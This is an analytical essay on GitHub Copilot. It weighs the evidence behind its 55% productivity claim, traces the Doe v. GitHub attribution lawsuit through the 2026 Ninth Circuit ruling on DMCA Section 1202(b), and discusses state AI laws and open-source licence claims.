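McKinley correctly expected "a slew" of state AI laws. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) counted 136 enacted in 2025. Only 26 of them placed specific duties on private companies or people who develop or deploy AI, and most of those were narrow, so the burden on open-source developers is smaller than the total suggests.

A year after the SB 1047 veto, California passed a law on frontier models, the most capable AI models. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). In September 2026 the state joined Connecticut and Virginia in creating a framework for independent AI audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).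 Xinhua reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the audit bills because it feared that rules would differ from state to state.

The more specific danger for open source is that state bills often do not distinguish those who develop AI from those who deploy it. Katie Steen-James, the Open Source Initiative's US policy manager, makes this complaint in All Things Open's *How to engage with policy makers when you’re a developer*. Some proposals also fail McKinley's test of practicality. In June 2026 California was again considering AB 412, which would require developers to identify and disclose the copyrighted works in their training data. Mullin (2026) called compliance practically impossible in *California’s AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

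A federal law could replace some of this patchwork, but McKinley did not expect a comprehensive one within a year. Two years later, Congress had still not passed one. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Also in September, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on the safety of frontier models.

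## Copilot, attribution and the developers' lawsuit

In November 2024, McKinley called Copilot "a co-pilot, not an autopilot", meaning, as Foo reported it, that developers keep control of their code. In the same interview she said programming may become "less about syntax and more about translating ideas into code", which would open it to more people. But control depends on being able to judge Copilot's suggestions, and many of those people could not spot a mistake in the code they accepted.

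Even an expert cannot tell from a Copilot suggestion alone whether it repeats someone else's code, or what credit that person's licence requires. A group of programmers had been suing GitHub over this for two years when the interview appeared. Neither The Asian Banker nor Tech Brew reported any comment from McKinley on the case, and GitHub's legal arguments come from its court filings.

### The 55% figure

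According to Foo, McKinley also said that Copilot had raised productivity by up to 55% for specific tasks. The number comes from an experiment that Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) described in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. They hired 95 professional programmers through the freelancing site Upwork and asked them to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. The 45 programmers randomly chosen to receive Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes the others took. The sample was small and the estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 21% to 89%.

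"Up to 55%" therefore presents the average result on one task as the upper limit for several. (It also understates the gain in one way, since someone who needs 44% of the time can do more than twice as much in an hour.) The task also suited Copilot, because public code contains many simple web servers and the participants did not have to understand a large existing program first. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub.

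Later trials in real workplaces found smaller effects. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2024) studied 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, and found those with access to Copilot completed about 26% more tasks. In 2025 METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, mostly a rival to Copilot, but afterwards they believed the tools had saved them time.

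METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, suggested that AI made developers faster. Those from the first trial were about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster, but both results were also consistent with no effect. METR thought these figures were probably too low, because some developers refused to take on work that they might have to do without AI. The 55% figure is sound evidence about one short exercise in 2022, but it is a poor guide to how much AI speeds up a whole job or to the effect of the agents GitHub now sells.

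### The complaint and GitHub's technical answers

The programmers, who are anonymous, sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in a federal court in San Francisco in November 2022. They proposed a class action, in which they would represent other developers in the same position. *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (Miller, 2026), the appeal court's opinion, summarises their complaint. Copilot learned statistical patterns from billions of lines of code, including all available public repositories on GitHub, and uses them to predict what should follow a developer's prompt. The programmers allege that Copilot sometimes reproduces this code without the credit its licence requires, and their complaint gives examples they call "essentially verbatim".

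GitHub has two technical answers. The first is an optional filter that blocks suggestions matching public code. It checks each suggestion, together with about 150 characters of surrounding code, against an index of public code on GitHub. GitHub announced the second, code referencing, in August 2023, nine months after the lawsuit began. Users who allow matches can see links to the repositories containing the same code and the licences GitHub has found there. They can then add the credit or discard the suggestion.

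GitHub estimates that fewer than 1% of Copilot's suggestions match public code. Matches are more common when Copilot has little surrounding code to work from, as in a new, almost empty file. But if each of the 1.8 million users in 2024 had seen 20 suggestions a day, and one in 200 had matched, Copilot would have produced 180,000 matches daily. Not all of these would infringe anyone's rights, because some code is so short or standard that many people write it independently.

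Code referencing helps developers who want to comply with a licence. It also weakens any argument that giving credit is technically impossible, at least for close matches. But users still have to do the work of complying themselves, and the feature cannot identify code missing from GitHub's index.

### The early rulings

The main claim that reached the appeal court rests on Section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law of 1998. The section protects copyright management information, which includes the author's name, the copyright notice and the licence terms attached to a work. It forbids people to intentionally remove or alter this information without permission, or to distribute copies knowing that someone has done so. They violate the section only if they also know, or have reason to know, that their action will help or hide an infringement.

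The programmers did not bring an ordinary copyright infringement claim. One likely reason is that American authors must normally register their copyright before they can bring one, and few open-source developers do. A DMCA claim does not require registration. It also allows a court to award between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation without proof of financial loss, which is a considerable advantage for code that people give away.

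In May 2023, Judge Jon Tigar issued what Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, GitHub Must Face IP Claims in Suit Over Coding Tool* (2023) called a mixed ruling. He let the DMCA claim go ahead and dismissed several others, including fraud and negligence, but allowed the programmers to rewrite some of those. According to Skadden's *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight Into How Courts View AI* (2024), the programmers could seek an order against future copying but not damages, because they had not shown that Copilot had reproduced their own code.

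The programmers responded by adding examples of output that matched code some of them had written. But their complaint also alleged that Copilot produced modified versions more often than exact copies. That allegation weakened their DMCA claim, which Tigar dismissed in January 2024 with permission to try again. He applied the identicality requirement, under which removing copyright management information is unlawful only if the resulting copy is identical to the original.

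Tigar dismissed the claim for good on 24 June 2024. The programmers had still not identified a "single example" of an identical copy, according to Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed*. In the same order, he rejected their requests for punitive damages and for the profits they said the companies had unjustly made, according to National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case*. When he unsealed the ruling on 5 July, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, GitHub Beat Digital Copyright Claims From Programmers* (2024) reported that he had allowed the claims for breach of open-source licences to continue.

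An American appeal normally has to wait until the whole case is over, but on 27 September 2024 Tigar certified the DMCA question for an immediate appeal. According to Venable's *DMCA Question Certified for Appellate Court in Action Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2024), this was one of the first times a district court had done so in a case about AI. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for California and other western states, agreed to decide whether the law covers only identical copies.

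### The arguments on appeal

By the time the parties had filed their main briefs, neither side was defending a strict identicality requirement. *Appellants' Reply Brief* (Saveri, Young and colleagues, 2025) quotes GitHub and Microsoft as denying any "freestanding, unbending requirement" for a literal match. The companies now treated a lack of identicality as strong evidence that nobody had removed any notices. They argued that Copilot writes new code that may resemble the programmers' work, and that the complaint did not show it removing notices from a copy of the original.

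The programmers' lawyers replied that the companies had won in the lower court with the strict rule and could not replace it with a new argument on appeal. They also said the new argument raised questions of fact about how Copilot works, which the court should not settle before hearing evidence. The lawyers argued that the companies copied files containing the notices and then deleted the notices, either while preparing the training data or when Copilot generated its output. They denied that respecting copyright would stop AI development and pointed to licensing deals the companies had signed with News Corp, the Associated Press and Reddit.

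The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025) and Public Knowledge, another digital rights group, filed a brief supporting GitHub. The foundation argued that the DMCA had not created a new right of attribution and that the court should not create one. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, later called the programmers' theory an attempt to stretch a narrow provision into a new source of liability. If leaving a name off a similar work counted as removal, even a programmer who rewrote a familiar routine from memory, without using AI, could face the DMCA's fixed damages despite never having deleted a notice.

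Other groups lined up in ways that do not fit a simple contest between developers and technology companies. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github* lists the briefs:

| Side supported | Groups that filed |
|---|---|
| The programmers | The Authors Guild, the Association of American Publishers, the News/Media Alliance and an international publishers' association, in a joint brief |
| GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI | Chamber of Progress with the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA); the Electronic Frontier Foundation with Public Knowledge; the Authors Alliance; a group of intellectual property professors |
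| Neither | ACT, The App Association |

The programmers' supporters were mostly publishers, whose interest in strong copyright extends well beyond software. No open-source organisation filed a brief for either side. That is understandable, because developers who want credit for their own work also depend on being free to study and adapt other people's.

### What the Ninth Circuit decided

The court heard the case on 11 February 2026 and ruled for the companies on 16 September. It first rejected their argument that the programmers lacked standing, meaning an injury real enough to sue over. It found that the programmers had plausibly alleged a substantial risk that Copilot would reproduce their code without credit.

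The programmers lost because Miller, writing for the three judges, concluded that Copilot does not "remove or alter" copyright management information. He reasoned that it creates new works that never contained the information, rather than taking it off an existing copy. The ban on distributing works whose information someone has removed could not help the programmers either, because it also depends on a removal.

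This reasoning turns on what happened to an existing copy, so an exact match is neither necessary nor sufficient. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) welcomed the result but acknowledged that similarity between two works can still be circumstantial evidence of removal. Suppose a programmer publishes a sorting function with her name and licence at the top of the file:

| What happens to the function | Position under Section 1202(b) after the ruling |
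|---|---|
| A company copies the file, deletes her name, changes a few variables and sells it | She can allege removal, although the copy is not identical |
| Copilot generates a very similar function without her name | The similarity and the missing name are not enough by themselves |
| A company deletes her name from the file before using it to train a model | The court did not decide |

The third row is the programmers' claim about training inputs. The court treated it as forfeited, so they could no longer rely on it in the appeal. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that they had not given sufficient notice that they wanted to pursue it. This omission hurt their case, because deleting a notice from a stored file is much closer to the ordinary meaning of "remove" than generating code without one. Another plaintiff could still bring this claim,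 but would need evidence of how the company prepared its data and would have to show that the company knew, or had reason to know, that the deletion would help or hide infringement.

The ruling is a persuasive reading of the statute but a less satisfying answer to the programmers' grievance, since a developer whose code reappears almost word for word still loses the credit. Section 1202(b) is a poor substitute for a right to attribution for software, which Congress could create.

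### The licence claims

The two contract claims were not part of the appeal. In *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026), Duane O'Brien, executive director of the Open Source Initiative, said the court had not decided whether the companies honoured the developers' licences. He said this claim was still before the district court and that almost every open-source licence clearly requires copies to keep the notice. Karen Sandler of the Software Freedom Conservancy warned that it was "very easy to overread this decision", which also left open whether generating the code could infringe copyright.

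These claims are closer to the real dispute because they concern whether the companies kept the terms on which developers shared their code. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeal court accepted that the attribution terms of an open-source licence can be legally enforceable. But the widely used MIT licence requires the notice in copies or "substantial portions" of the software, and a court may not think a few suggested lines are substantial. GitHub could also argue that its terms of service gave it separate permission to use code on its site. Missing credit is also hard to value in money, so an order changing how Copilot works may be a more realistic aim than large damages.

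There appear to be no reports of anyone asking the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. The normal deadline was 30 September, although the court can extend it. If no one asked, the programmers have until 15 December 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to take the case. There also appear to be no reports of a new decision on the contract claims, so no court has yet ruled on whether Copilot breaches the licences.

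### Speaking for developers while fighting some of them

GitHub asks lawmakers to protect open-source developers while defending Copilot, a paid product, against developers who say it takes their work without credit. Unease about Copilot extends beyond the handful of people suing. The Software Freedom Conservancy stopped using GitHub for its own projects in June 2022, partly because of Copilot, and urged others to leave.

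The best reply is that GitHub can disagree with some of the developers it represents and still be right about a particular law. The AI Act's exemption helps developers, including those who dislike Copilot, whether or not Copilot respects their licences. GitHub has also supported developers on other copyright questions. It backed exemptions for security researchers from Section 1201, the part of the DMCA that restricts breaking digital locks, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026). The anonymous programmers do not speak for all developers either. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which does not sell an AI coding tool, agreed with GitHub about Section 1202(b).

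This reply works for the exemption but not for rules about training data, where McKinley was wary of full disclosure. GitHub sells a product trained on other people's code, and fuller disclosure could help those people find out whether a company had used their work and deleted their notices. Lawmakers should hear from the developers directly about these rules rather than rely on GitHub to speak for them.
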